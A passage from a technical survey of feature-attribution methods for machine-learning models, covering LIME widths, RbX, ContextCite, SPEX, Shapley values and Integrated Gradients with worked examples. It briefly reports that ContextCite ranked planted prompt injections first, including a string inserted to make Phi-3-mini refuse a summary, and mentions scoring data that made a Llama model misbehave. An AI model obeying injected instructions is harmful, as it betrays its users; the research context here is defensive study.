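That analysis weights samples by their distance from x in the original features. LIME's software instead counts the features for which a sample falls in a different bin from x. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) studies this version and finds that, for a linear model, the width has no effect on the coefficients but the number of bins does. With ten features spread evenly between −10 and 10 and an input near the middle, four bins gave clearly nonzero coefficients, while five bins gave coefficients near zero for all ten features. For a non-linear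 model of wine data, the width still mattered, and one coefficient changed sign as it varied.

Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths because all the coefficients shrink to zero at very small ones. They consider the default, √(0.75d) for d features, satisfactory. But at that width, a sample that shares no bin with x still gets about half the weight of one that shares them all. Since the samples come from the whole range of the training data, the default explanation is hardly local. Tan and colleagues found that the default width for images is instead too narrow. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) add in *Regional Explanations* that the width is especially hard to tune when there are many features.

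### A limit for each feature

The neighbourhood can also be a box with a separate limit δ_j for each feature. An engineer might base the limits on each sensor's measurement error, while a loan applicant might base them on how much she could change each feature within a year.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, make each limit proportional to the feature's own value:

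δ_j = x_j / s

Here s sets the size of the box. The Local Attribution paper argues that features with larger values can have more room because they are usually less sensitive to change. Its method moves the input inside the box using adversarial attacks, which are changes chosen to alter the model's prediction. For each feature, it then averages the change multiplied by the slope of the loss.

For the loan applicant, proportional limits reverse the ranking that equal limits gave. With s = 10, her savings of $6,000 could move by $600 and her debt of $32,000 by $3,200. Savings could then shift her score by 1.2 points and debt by 1.6, so debt would rank first. Within one linear region, proportional limits always give the same ranking as the absolute value of Gradient × Input. Like Gradient × Input, they also depend on where zero is set. An applicant with no savings would have a limit of zero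 for savings, so savings could not affect her score.

Zhu and colleagues report an average improvement of 38% over earlier methods on the insertion score, which tracks the output as the top-ranked features are added one by one to an empty input. Most of those partly empty inputs lie far outside the box, so the improvement is weak evidence that the method measures local importance well.

### Regions set by the output

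The user may find it easier to decide which predictions count as close than which inputs do. *RbX* (Lemhadri, Li and Hastie, 2022) therefore starts from a tolerance on the prediction. If the model predicts 13, for example, the user might treat predictions from 10 to 20 as close. For a yes-or-no decision, the neighbourhood can be every input that gets the same decision as x.

This region can have a complicated shape, so RbX approximates it by a polytope, which is a region with flat sides:

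1. Take a set of representative inputs, such as the training data, and scale each feature to a standard deviation of 1. Keep only the inputs whose predictions fall outside the tolerance.
2. Move each of them along a straight line towards x until its prediction reaches the edge of the tolerance.
3. Choose the resulting boundary point nearest to x and estimate the model's gradient there. Draw a flat plane through the point at right angles to the gradient, and keep the side that contains x.
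4. Discard all boundary points that are not strictly inside the plane. Repeat step 3 with the nearest remaining point until none are left or the number of planes reaches a limit.
5. For each feature, measure how far x must move in that feature alone to leave the polytope.

The last figure is the escape distance. A short distance means the feature has high local importance, and an infinite distance means it has none. The user can read each distance in the feature's own units, but ranking the features requires a common scale, so RbX compares the distances in standard deviations.

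The polytope can be used to detect features that matter only in combination. Take f(x) = x₁x₂ at the origin, with a tolerance of ±0.5 on the output. The slope in each feature is zero there, and changing either feature alone leaves the output at zero. The nearest boundary points lie on the diagonals, where each feature is about 0.71 from zero. The four planes through these points form a diamond, which gives each feature an escape distance of about 1.4.

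The drawback is that an escape distance doesn't tell the user what a change to that feature alone would do. Lemhadri and colleagues explained a small decision tree's prediction for a credit applicant with a risk score of 61 and a credit inquiry within the past month. The escape distances were 2.5 points for the risk score, 0.58 months for the time since the last inquiry, and infinite for every other feature. Making both changes would turn the classification from bad to good, but changing any single feature would not, so an applicant who read the distances as separate options would be misled.

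Step 4 can also drop a feature that matters. The applicant in the loan example needs an income of at least $50,000 and either more savings or less debt, so every point on the approval boundary has an income of at least $50,000. If the first plane is at that income, step 4 discards all the boundary points and the algorithm stops. Savings and debt would then have infinite escape distances, although she can't get the loan by raising her income alone.

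In simulations with four kinds of model and 1,000 inputs each, RbX recovered the relevant features at least as well as LIME, SHAP and the gradient, and recovered them perfectly for three of the four models. For those three, however, the researchers counted every feature the model used anywhere as relevant at every input. This favoured methods that use the model's outputs far from x, and RbX used outputs as far away as the decision boundary.

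The ranking of features still depends on scale when the user sets a tolerance ε on the output. In the cubic model at the start of this section, changing the output by ε requires moving x₁ by the cube root of ε, or x₂ by ε/0.15. The smaller move is in x₂ when ε is below about 0.058, and in x₁ when ε is above that. The user still has to choose ε, but it is on the scale of the predictions, where they may know what difference matters.

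### Searching for a stable region

Another approach is to let the data suggest the neighbourhood. Tohidian, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, propose ℓ-MCR, which searches around x for a region where the behaviour of the model or the data is stable. They prove that the search is consistent, meaning that it reliably detects such regions given enough data. (R-LOCO, by Amoukou and Brunel, also divides the inputs into regions, according to which features the predictions depend on.)

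Within the region, ℓ-MCR uses model class reliance, a measure from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), instead of a single best linear fit. The paper defines a model's reliance on a feature as, roughly, how much the model's error grows when the feature's values are scrambled. Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance among all models in a class that have error within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

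The range is useful when features overlap. Suppose two features are almost equal throughout the region and the output is their sum. A linear model can give either one a weight of 2, or both a weight of 1, and predict about equally well. A single fit would pick one of these solutions, perhaps because of noise in the sample. The range would run from zero to a high value for each feature, so the user would learn that a good model needs at least one of them but neither in particular. If the lowest reliance on a feature were high, every good model in the class would need it.

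Tohidian and colleagues found local patterns in synthetic and real data that global methods missed. But their range describes what good local predictors could use, which may differ from what the original model uses. In the example of two overlapping features, the ranges would hardly change if the original model used only the first feature and doubled it. The user must still choose the margin, and a larger margin can only widen the ranges.

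### Inputs unlike any real data

Most of these methods query the model at inputs that nobody has observed. LIME for tables samples each feature separately, so its samples lose any correlation between features in the training data. Lemhadri and colleagues mention that a graduation date could come before the date of birth.

Even small perturbations can produce unrealistic inputs when features are correlated. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.14 in the data. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each feature typically changes that difference by 0.71, five times as much. Each feature's new value looks ordinary by itself, but the combination is extreme.

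Training does little to constrain a model's outputs at such inputs. Two models can agree on all realistic inputs but disagree on unrealistic ones, and a method that samples the unrealistic ones will give the two models different scores. Zhu and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that follow a path from x to a baseline. For example, halfway from (6, 8, 6, 10) to zero is (3, 4, 3, 5), which may never occur in practice. However, they class an input as outside the distribution if the model's decision there differs from its decision at x, so when x is a refused applicant, every approved applicant counts as outside the distribution.

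*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) counts an attribution as valid only if the method builds it from real data, without any synthetic inputs. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP fail this requirement. DLIME meets it because it clusters the training data and fits a linear model to the cluster around x. DLIME's scores therefore reflect how the model behaves on the kind of data it will receive. But there may be few real inputs near x, especially when there are many features, so either the neighbourhood has to grow or the fit becomes unreliable.

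Li and Ting avoid the small neighbourhood with their own method, DFAX. For each feature, it compares how common x's value is among inputs that the model puts in the same class as x with how common it is among all the others:

score of feature j = density of x_j in the predicted class − density of x_j in the other classes

DFAX needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so it works even when nobody can query the model again. But it measures how features are associated with predictions, not how the prediction responds when a feature changes. If the model uses one feature and ignores a near-copy of it, both get almost the same score. If the predicted class depends on whether two features have the same sign, each feature alone may have the same distribution in both classes, and both then score zero even though they are the only features the model uses.

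Real data have a more basic limit. If two features always change together, real inputs can't show what would happen if only one of them changed, which is what local importance measures. Li and Ting accept that LIME and SHAP serve a different aim, understanding the model over the whole input space, but they see few practical uses for it. One use is in auditing. To find out whether a watermark affects a diagnosis, an auditor may need to add it to a scan from a hospital that never uses it, even though the result is unlike the training data.

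As a compromise, RbX lets the user define a "trustworthy region" of plausible inputs. The user can build it by training a classifier to distinguish real inputs from random ones and keeping the inputs that look real enough. If x can't escape the polytope in some direction without leaving this region, RbX sets the escape distance in that direction to infinity. Lemhadri and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from the crime rate and the number of rooms whether homes in a Boston neighbourhood have a median value below $20,000. For one neighbourhood, the region ruled out escape through higher crime, because no places with similar homes and a different prediction had such high crime rates. The user then can't tell from an infinite distance whether the model ignores the feature or responds to it only at implausible values.

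## Selecting a short list from many features

A thousand scores are too many to read, so most methods report only a few. The simplest rule is to keep the k highest, but k is fixed before the scores are known. If the scores are 9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, a top-three list includes two features that barely matter. If twenty scores fall between 5 and 5.2, the list leaves out seventeen features that matter about as much as the three it keeps.

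A threshold lets the length of the list vary, so it may return one feature, two hundred or none. The threshold can be an absolute effect, such as "removing this passage at least halves the probability of the answer", or a share of the output. Either kind of threshold makes an arbitrary cut when the scores just above and below it differ by less than the sampling error.

Both rules also judge features one at a time, which can miss the best set. Suppose a language model answers a question from three passages, the first two of which contain the same fact. Its support for the answer is 3 if it has either or both of those two, and the third passage adds 1. Removing one passage at a time lowers the support by 0, 0 and 1, so the third passage ranks highest. But removing the first two together lowers it by 3, more than removing any other pair.

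### The L1 penalty

A linear fit can also produce a short list directly, through a penalty on the size of its coefficients. The Lasso minimises

(1/2n) Σ (y_i − b − w · v_i)² + λ Σ |w_j|

where y_i is the model's output on the i-th of n altered inputs, v_i lists that input's features, b is a constant, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the L1 penalty.

To see why it sets coefficients to exactly zero, take a feature with variance 1 that varies independently of the others, and let ŵ be its coefficient without a penalty. The part of the objective that depends on its weight w is then

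½(w − ŵ)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − ŵ + λ. If ŵ is between 0 and λ, the slope is positive at every positive w, so reducing w lowers the expression until w reaches zero. The same argument applies to negative coefficients. The solution therefore moves ŵ towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if |ŵ| is smaller than λ. With λ = 0.5, a coefficient of 3 becomes 2.5 and a coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0. A squared penalty, (λ/2)w², would turn them into 2 and 0.27. Its slope, λw, approaches zero as w does, so it shrinks nonzero coefficients without making them exactly zero.

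With independent features and plenty of samples, the Lasso only sets coefficients below a threshold in magnitude to zero and shrinks the rest. It is more useful when there are fewer samples than features, where ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

The Lasso can give a feature a coefficient of zero even though the model uses it, when another feature carries the same information. Suppose a bank records income twice, from payslips and from tax returns, and the two figures are equal in every sample. Its model adds them together, so it uses both equally. As with the overlapping features in the last section, weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit equally well, and the L1 penalty is the same for all three. The usual algorithm starts from zero and adjusts one coefficient at a time, so it gives all the weight to whichever column comes first in the table. If the tax figures were 1% higher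 in every sample, the same predictions would need a slightly smaller coefficient on the tax column, and the Lasso would keep only that column. A squared penalty would split the weight almost evenly.

Varying the two figures independently solves this problem, because they no longer move together in the samples. But with few samples, some features will still move together by chance. When 98 features are randomly switched on or off in 32 copies of the input, the most correlated pair typically has a correlation of about 0.6.

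### ContextCite

Language models are the hard case. A prompt may hold thousands of words, each call to the model is slow, and testing one feature at a time takes a call per feature. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the Lasso to find which parts of a supplied text led a model to write a given statement:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make altered copies of it, removing each source with probability one half.
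3. For each copy, compute the probability p that the model would produce the original statement.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear fit better.
5. Fit a Lasso that predicts the log-odds from the list of sources present. The coefficients are the scores.

The experiments used between 32 and 256 model calls. These can run in parallel, and the same calls can be used for every statement in the response. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In sparse regression, the number of samples needed is known to grow like k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter.

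The ContextCite paper tests the method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA, with questions about whole Wikipedia articles (166 sentences on average), HotpotQA, with questions that draw on several documents (42 sentences), and CNN DailyMail, with news summaries (32 sentences). It measures how far the log-probability of the statement falls when the top one, three or five sources are removed, and how well the scores predict the ranking of random removals. With 32 calls to the model, ContextCite matched or beat rankings by attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removal of one source at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Removing one source at a time finds the best list of one by definition, but it takes 166 calls for an average TyDi QA article.

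ContextCite also ranked planted instructions ("prompt injections") first more than 95% of the time, though two of the test sets had only about twenty cases each. In one of the failures, the researchers had inserted a string meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite gave the top rank to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. But the model refused to summarise the article even without the inserted string.

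The neighbourhood here is very wide because a typical copy is missing half the text and all copies count equally. This avoids the vanishing weights that Tan and colleagues found in LIME for images, but it also means that each score is a passage's average effect when half of the other passages are missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call their linear model global.

The width helps when two passages repeat each other. In the three-passage example, each copy adds 3 when the other is missing, which is half the time, so the fit gives it a coefficient of 1.5. The third, minor passage gets 1, so the copies now rank first, as they should. But with m copies, each one matters only when all the others are missing, and its coefficient is 3/2^(m−1). With three copies that is 0.75, and the minor passage ranks first again. With many copies, the penalty removes them all, and the list omits the fact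 the answer depends on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure.

A model gives the same answer after a passage is removed if it can get the information from another passage or from memory. Later measurements support this. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) applied a filter that removes each element of a page in turn and keeps only questions where one removal clearly matters. The filter kept 68% of 115 questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but 37% of 30 questions whose evidence was repeated. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal scores can separate claims a model took from retrieved text from those it already knew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ContextCite with 64 calls scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B. Across six models, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and removing the whole text scored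 between 0.619 and 0.751.

A low score is correct in these cases, because no single passage has much local importance while the others are present. But a low score doesn't mean the model isn't using the passage.

### SPEX and its successors

A fit with one coefficient per feature also misses the effects of features in combination. In the review phrase "never fails to impress", such a fit gives "never" and "fails" each a positive coefficient, although each word is negative by itself. *ContextCite*'s linear fit has the same limitation, and *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) criticises it for smoothing over non-linear effects.

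Adding a term for every pair of features, every triple and so on can repair the fit. For the two copied passages, a pair term makes it exact. The support they give is 3v₁ + 3v₂ − 3v₁v₂, where v is 1 for a passage that is present and 0 for one that is missing. With 1,000 features, however, this method needs about 500,000 pair terms and 166 million triple terms.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for the few large terms without listing the rest. They write the output as a sum of terms, one for each set of features, where a term changes sign whenever one feature in its set switches on or off. (This is a Fourier transform for on/off inputs.) The search uses that sign change:

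1. Choose the masks so that the terms fall into a few hundred bins. If few terms are large, most bins contain at most one of them.
2. Repeat the measurements with certain features switched. A bin's sign flips if its large term includes an odd number of those features.
3. Read the pattern of flips as a message in an error-correcting code, which identifies the features in the term even if some of the signs are wrong.
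4. Subtract the terms found so far and search again.

This took between about 1,000 and 43,000 model calls, depending on the length of the input and the number of bins. The main results used the largest setting, which needs at least 16,000 calls. An exhaustive search would take fewer calls for the shortest inputs, which have eleven words and therefore only 2,048 subsets.

Kang and colleagues used 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and 100 examples each from HotpotQA and DROP with Llama-3.2-3B. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per input. In the table, 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

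| Input | Terms found | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP's figures are very poor, but its scores have to add up to the output and were not meant to predict it when half the input is removed, so LIME is the fairer comparison. SPEX's gain over LIME ranges from slight to large. On HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 63 sentences, Faith-Banzhaf, which fits a score for every pair or triple of sentences, did slightly better than SPEX, but SPEX did better on shorter inputs.

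*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of calls by about a factor of ten. It uses the fact that when a set of features has a large term, some of its subsets usually do too. For example, if "never", "fails" and "impress" matter as a triple, some of the pairs and single words in it tend to matter. In 20 sentiment and image-captioning examples, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one feature from one of the largest terms were also among the largest. Gradient-boosted decision trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX queries the language model on random masks, trains the trees to imitate it, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

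ProxySPEX makes α × n × log₂(n) calls to the model for n features, with α between 2 and 8. That is about 770 calls for 64 sentences when α is 2, and 37,000 for 512 words when α is 8. The tests used longer inputs from the same three datasets and captioned photographs from MS-COCO, with the Lasso and SPEX as baselines. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15–25% better than the Lasso, whose accuracy stopped improving as the number of calls grew. Removing the features ProxySPEX chose also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the Lasso chose. Both gains depend on the hierarchy. The trees did poorly in simulations with large three-feature terms but no matching pairs or single terms.

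The trees only approximate the model, so their interactions may differ from the model's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, therefore estimate the trees' errors and correct for them. Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the previous best methods at small and large budgets. One explanation of an image-text model took 2,048 calls to the model. The correction reliably improves the scores of single features, but for interactions its random error grows quickly with the number of features, and they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30. Users explaining interactions in a long prompt therefore still have to rely on the uncorrected trees.

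### Focus-LIME

Another way to save calls is to discard most of the text before fitting anything. *AttriBoT* (2024) used a smaller model to prune passages before attribution. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single words in long documents. It first runs LIME on a lightweight proxy model to select the top few paragraphs, then the top few sentences within them. It then runs LIME on the target model for only the remaining words, keeping the rest of the document fixed.

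Liu and colleagues tested Focus-LIME on yes/no questions about legal contracts (CUAD) and scientific papers (Qasper), with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 as the target models and Qwen3-30B-A3B as the main proxy. The baselines were LIME on the whole document with 1,000 calls to the target, and LIME on the proxy alone with 10,000 calls to the proxy. The score was the average fall in the probability of the model's answer as up to 100 of the top-ranked words were deleted. With GPT-4o, Focus-LIME scored 0.481 on contracts and 0.287 on papers, while both baselines scored zero. A version that narrowed the text without a proxy did about as well (0.489 and 0.291), so the benefit comes from narrowing, and the proxy only reduces the number of calls to the target. Liu and colleagues report that it saves many calls but don't give a count.

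Zero is easy to beat, and the baselines included neither ContextCite nor SPEX. A contract with every other word missing is barely readable, so the model's answer may hardly depend on any single remaining word.

In a further test on film reviews, narrowing the neighbourhood improved the deletion score by 11.4% on average, and by 32.2% when ten words were deleted. But some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers narrowed the neighbourhood step by step for each review and reported the one that did best on this same score.

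On the contracts, a list twice as long as the passage lawyers had marked as evidence included 91% of the passage's words. Such a list is useful to someone checking a contract, but the overlap only shows agreement with the lawyers, and the model may have relied on other words.

Narrowing can miss important features. If the proxy discards a sentence that matters to the target, no later step can recover it. If the contract repeats the governing-law clause in a section that stays fixed, deleting words from the first copy may not change the target's output.

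### Internal features

The same selection problem arises inside a network, where the candidates are neurons or learned internal features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes attribution graphs, whose nodes are active internal features and output scores, and whose edges are first-order estimates of how one node affects another. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds such graphs from neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the sum of the model's top five output scores, and keeps the neuron if the product exceeds 0.5% of that sum. It then groups neurons with similar causes and effects and has a language model describe each group. For questions about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it recovered groups for Dallas, for Texas, and for "say Austin", which researchers had previously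 found by hand.

To make this tractable, the method treats each non-linear unit as multiplication by a constant measured on the given input. A neuron that is off gets a score near zero even if a modest change would switch it on, just as income had a slope of zero for the loan applicant although the cap was only $4,000 away. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the scores instead of relying on a single gradient. At each training step, they pick a random k, keep the k top-scoring components, replace the others with their values on a contrasting input, and adjust the scores to preserve the output. This produces one ranking trained to work at every length. Their method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding such components, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark gives most of its weight to large sets, so they added a measure that rewards small ones,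 and the method did well on that too.

### How concentrated importance is

A short list can be accurate only if a few features carry most of the importance. For a model that is linear in its on/off features, it is easy to say how much a list leaves out. If each feature is present half the time, feature j adds w_j²/4 to the variance of the output, so a list explains this share of the variation:

Σ w_j² over the list / Σ w_j² over all features

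Suppose 10 of 1,000 features have a weight of 1 and the other 990 have a weight of 0.1. The ten features with the largest weights explain only half the variation. If all the weights are positive, those ten account for just 9% of the drop in output from removing every feature. If all 1,000 weights were equal, any ten features would explain 1% of the variation.

In tests on real models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. Few sentences met this threshold, even in long articles. ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removing single words less well than the effects of removing sentences. The researchers suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other too strongly for a linear fit.

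For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX found about 80 terms, out of 2^1,000 or more possible ones, that explained 71% of the variation. But 80 terms is a long list for a person to read, many of them are combinations, and they leave 29% of the variation unexplained. Butler and colleagues needed about 200 terms to match the accuracy of their full trees.

*TAME* (2026) measured concentration in training data instead of prompts. It scored 409,330 tokens (words or parts of words) by their role in making a Llama model broadly misbehave after training on narrow data. The top 1% of tokens carried 9.6% of the total score, the top 5% carried 32.4% and the top 10% carried 50.5%. The score is spread very unevenly, but the top 10% is still about 41,000 tokens. Masking the top 40% cut the misbehaviour 23-fold.

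Studies of attention often report much greater concentration. In *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025), the largest 1% of attention scores were generally enough to keep 95% of a model's normal performance. But attention weights aren't attributions, as their poor results on Phi-3-mini illustrate. *Learning When to Attend* (2026) found that its models needed distant text at only a few positions in recall tasks, at more in retrieval and reasoning, and at many when they had to learn from examples in the prompt. A short list is therefore more likely to be enough for "which sentence gave this date?" than for "why did the model follow the pattern of these fifty examples?"

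The user can check a list by setting aside some of the masked copies before the fit, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend, and comparing the predicted outputs for those copies with the real ones. If a list of ten words predicts badly, a longer list may help. Larger features may also help, because a sentence can matter a lot even when no single word in it does.

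## Dividing the output among features relative to a baseline

Scores from slopes or linear fits don't have to add up to anything. For some purposes they should. If a model charges one customer $900 for insurance and the average customer $600, she may want to know how much of the extra $300 comes from each of her details. A method that can always split the difference in this way satisfies completeness:

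φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Here φ_j is the contribution of feature j and x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the average output over that distribution replaces f(x′). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not only to pick the top label.

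Completeness alone doesn't determine the split. A method that gave the whole $300 to the first feature in the table would satisfy it. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete, but they divide the difference by different rules.

### Shapley values

Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S take their values from x and all the others keep their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature j is

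φ_j = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. The second bracket is the change in output when j switches to its actual value after the features in S have already switched. The first is the share of all d! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The formula is therefore an average over all orders.

With the narrow pass as the baseline, the loan applicant's features can be switched in six orders. The table shows how many points each switch takes off the score.

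| Order of switching | Income | Savings | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, savings, debt | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Income, debt, savings | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Savings, income, debt | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Savings, debt, income | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Debt, income, savings | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Debt, savings, income | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Average | 6.3 | 4.3 | 7.3 |

Every row adds up to 18, so the averages do too. Switching income first takes off 14 points, because the cap drops to 40 while the other two figures would still give 54. Switching it last takes off nothing.

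Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which uses a distribution as the baseline. In SHAP, v(S) is the expected output given only the values of the features in S. With no features known, this is the model's average prediction, so the contributions explain how to get from the average to the prediction for x. A common approximation draws the unknown features independently of the known ones. For a linear model with independent features, the result is simple:

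φ_j = w_j (x_j − E[X_j])

This is the slope times the feature's distance from its average.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy completeness and two other rules. The first rule is that a missing feature must score zero. The second is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the output as before, whichever other features are present.

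The exact formula needs the output for 2^d sets, which is more than a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP's regression therefore uses only a sample of the sets. A set of s features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. This forces the fit to match the baseline output and the actual output exactly, which makes the scores complete.

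### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues instead move all the features from the baseline to x together, in a straight line, and add up the slopes along the way:

φ_j = (x_j − x′_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope in feature j along the line, and the first factor is how far the feature moves. Over each tiny step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its movement. Adding up the steps gives the full change in output, so the method is complete as long as the output doesn't jump along the line. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

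The main motivation was saturation, where a feature has had its effect and the output has levelled off. Consider

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A model has one feature, x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the contribution of x is 1, the whole output. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change to x, while the contribution measures the effect of moving x from 0 to 2.

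The two complete methods can disagree. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). The first feature is smaller all along the line from baseline to input, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to it. Under the Shapley rule, the output stays at 0 until both features have switched to their input values, so the second to switch receives the full 1, and each feature averages ½ over the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues say it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other. The loan model is also a minimum, which is why income contributes 6.3 points under the Shapley rule and nothing under Integrated Gradients.

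The contributions depend on the baseline as well as the rule. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, such as a black image, so that the contributions sum to roughly the output itself. But in Integrated Gradients, a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, because its score is multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline value. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero, as they do in Gradient × Input.

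### A ranking that changes while the slopes stay the same

Srinivas and Fleuret use a small example to show how contributions can conflict with local importance. Their model is

- x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1
- 3x₁ + x₂ when both features exceed 1
- 0 otherwise

The baseline is (0, 0). On the straight line to an input (t, t) with t above 1, both features first go from 0 to 1 with slopes of 1 and 3. They then go from 1 to t with slopes of 3 and 1. The contributions are therefore

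φ₁ = 1 + 3(t − 1) = 3t − 2

φ₂ = 3 + (t − 1) = t + 2

| Input | Slopes of x₁ and x₂ | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs are in the same linear region, where x₁ has three times the slope of x₂. Yet x₂ ranks first at the nearest input, the two tie at the next, and x₁ ranks first only at the farthest.

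Srinivas and Fleuret call the first two results counter-intuitive. The results are wrong as measures of local importance but reasonable as contributions. The output at (1.5, 1.5) is 6. It is already 4 where the line leaves the first region, and x₂ contributes 3 of that 4.

One might blame the odd rule that the output is 0 when only one feature exceeds 1. But the function

x₁ + 2 max(0, x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 max(0, x₂ − 1)

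has no jumps, matches the original in both of the regions that matter, and gives the same contributions. Its Shapley values are also the same, because it is a sum of separate functions of x₁ and x₂. In the original model, switching either feature alone gives an output of 0, so Shapley values would tie the features at all three inputs.

Moving the baseline into the second region corrects the ranking. The line from (1.1, 1.1) to (1.5, 1.5) stays in that region, so the contributions are 1.2 and 0.4, in proportion to the slopes. However, they now account for only the rise in output from 4.4 to 6, not the whole output. This is an example of a general conflict between completeness and local conditions, which the next section covers.

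### Scores for features that are switched off

SHAP averages over the whole population, so its scores can also depend on parts of the model that play no role at x. Amoukou and Brunel show this with six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1:

- f = x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is negative
- f = x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive

Take an input with a negative x₆. Changing x₃ or x₄ there has no effect on the output, even over their full ranges. To see why x₃ still gets a score, consider an order in which x₃ switches to its actual value before x₆ does. At that point x₆ is still random, and in half of the draws it is positive and the model uses x₃. Switching x₃ therefore changes the average output by x₃/2. If x₆ switches first, x₃ has no effect. Each happens in half of the orders, so the score of x₃ is x₃/4. The same reasoning for the other features gives

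φ₁ = ¾x₁, φ₂ = ¾x₂, φ₃ = ¼x₃, φ₄ = ¼x₄

φ₆ = ¼(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The scores add up to x₁ + x₂, as completeness requires, because the score of x₆ cancels those of x₃ and x₄. The inactive features can still outrank the active ones. For example, when x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.9, x₁ scores 0.15 and x₃ scores 0.225.

The problem gets worse if the other half of the model is used more often. If x₆ is positive with probability p, the scores of x₁ and x₃ become (1 − p/2)x₁ and (p/2)x₃. With p = 0.9, x₃ gets a weight of 0.45 and x₁ only 0.55, although the model's computation on this input has not changed.

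Theorem 2.1 of Amoukou and Brunel extends the result to any function that is linear on each of several boxes, again with independent features. Each box k adds a term to the score of feature j. If the feature doesn't help to set the sides of the boxes, that term is

a_{j,k} × (x_j − E[X_j]) × c_k

Here a_{j,k} is feature j's weight in box k, and c_k is the probability that an input lands in box k when feature j and a set S of other features are fixed at their values in x and the rest are drawn at random, averaged over the sets S with the Shapley weights. In the example, c_k is ¾ for the active box and ¼ for the other. It is positive for every box that real inputs can reach, so the weights in all those boxes affect the score. A feature that does set the sides of a box, such as x₆, gets an additional term that depends on the average output in that box.

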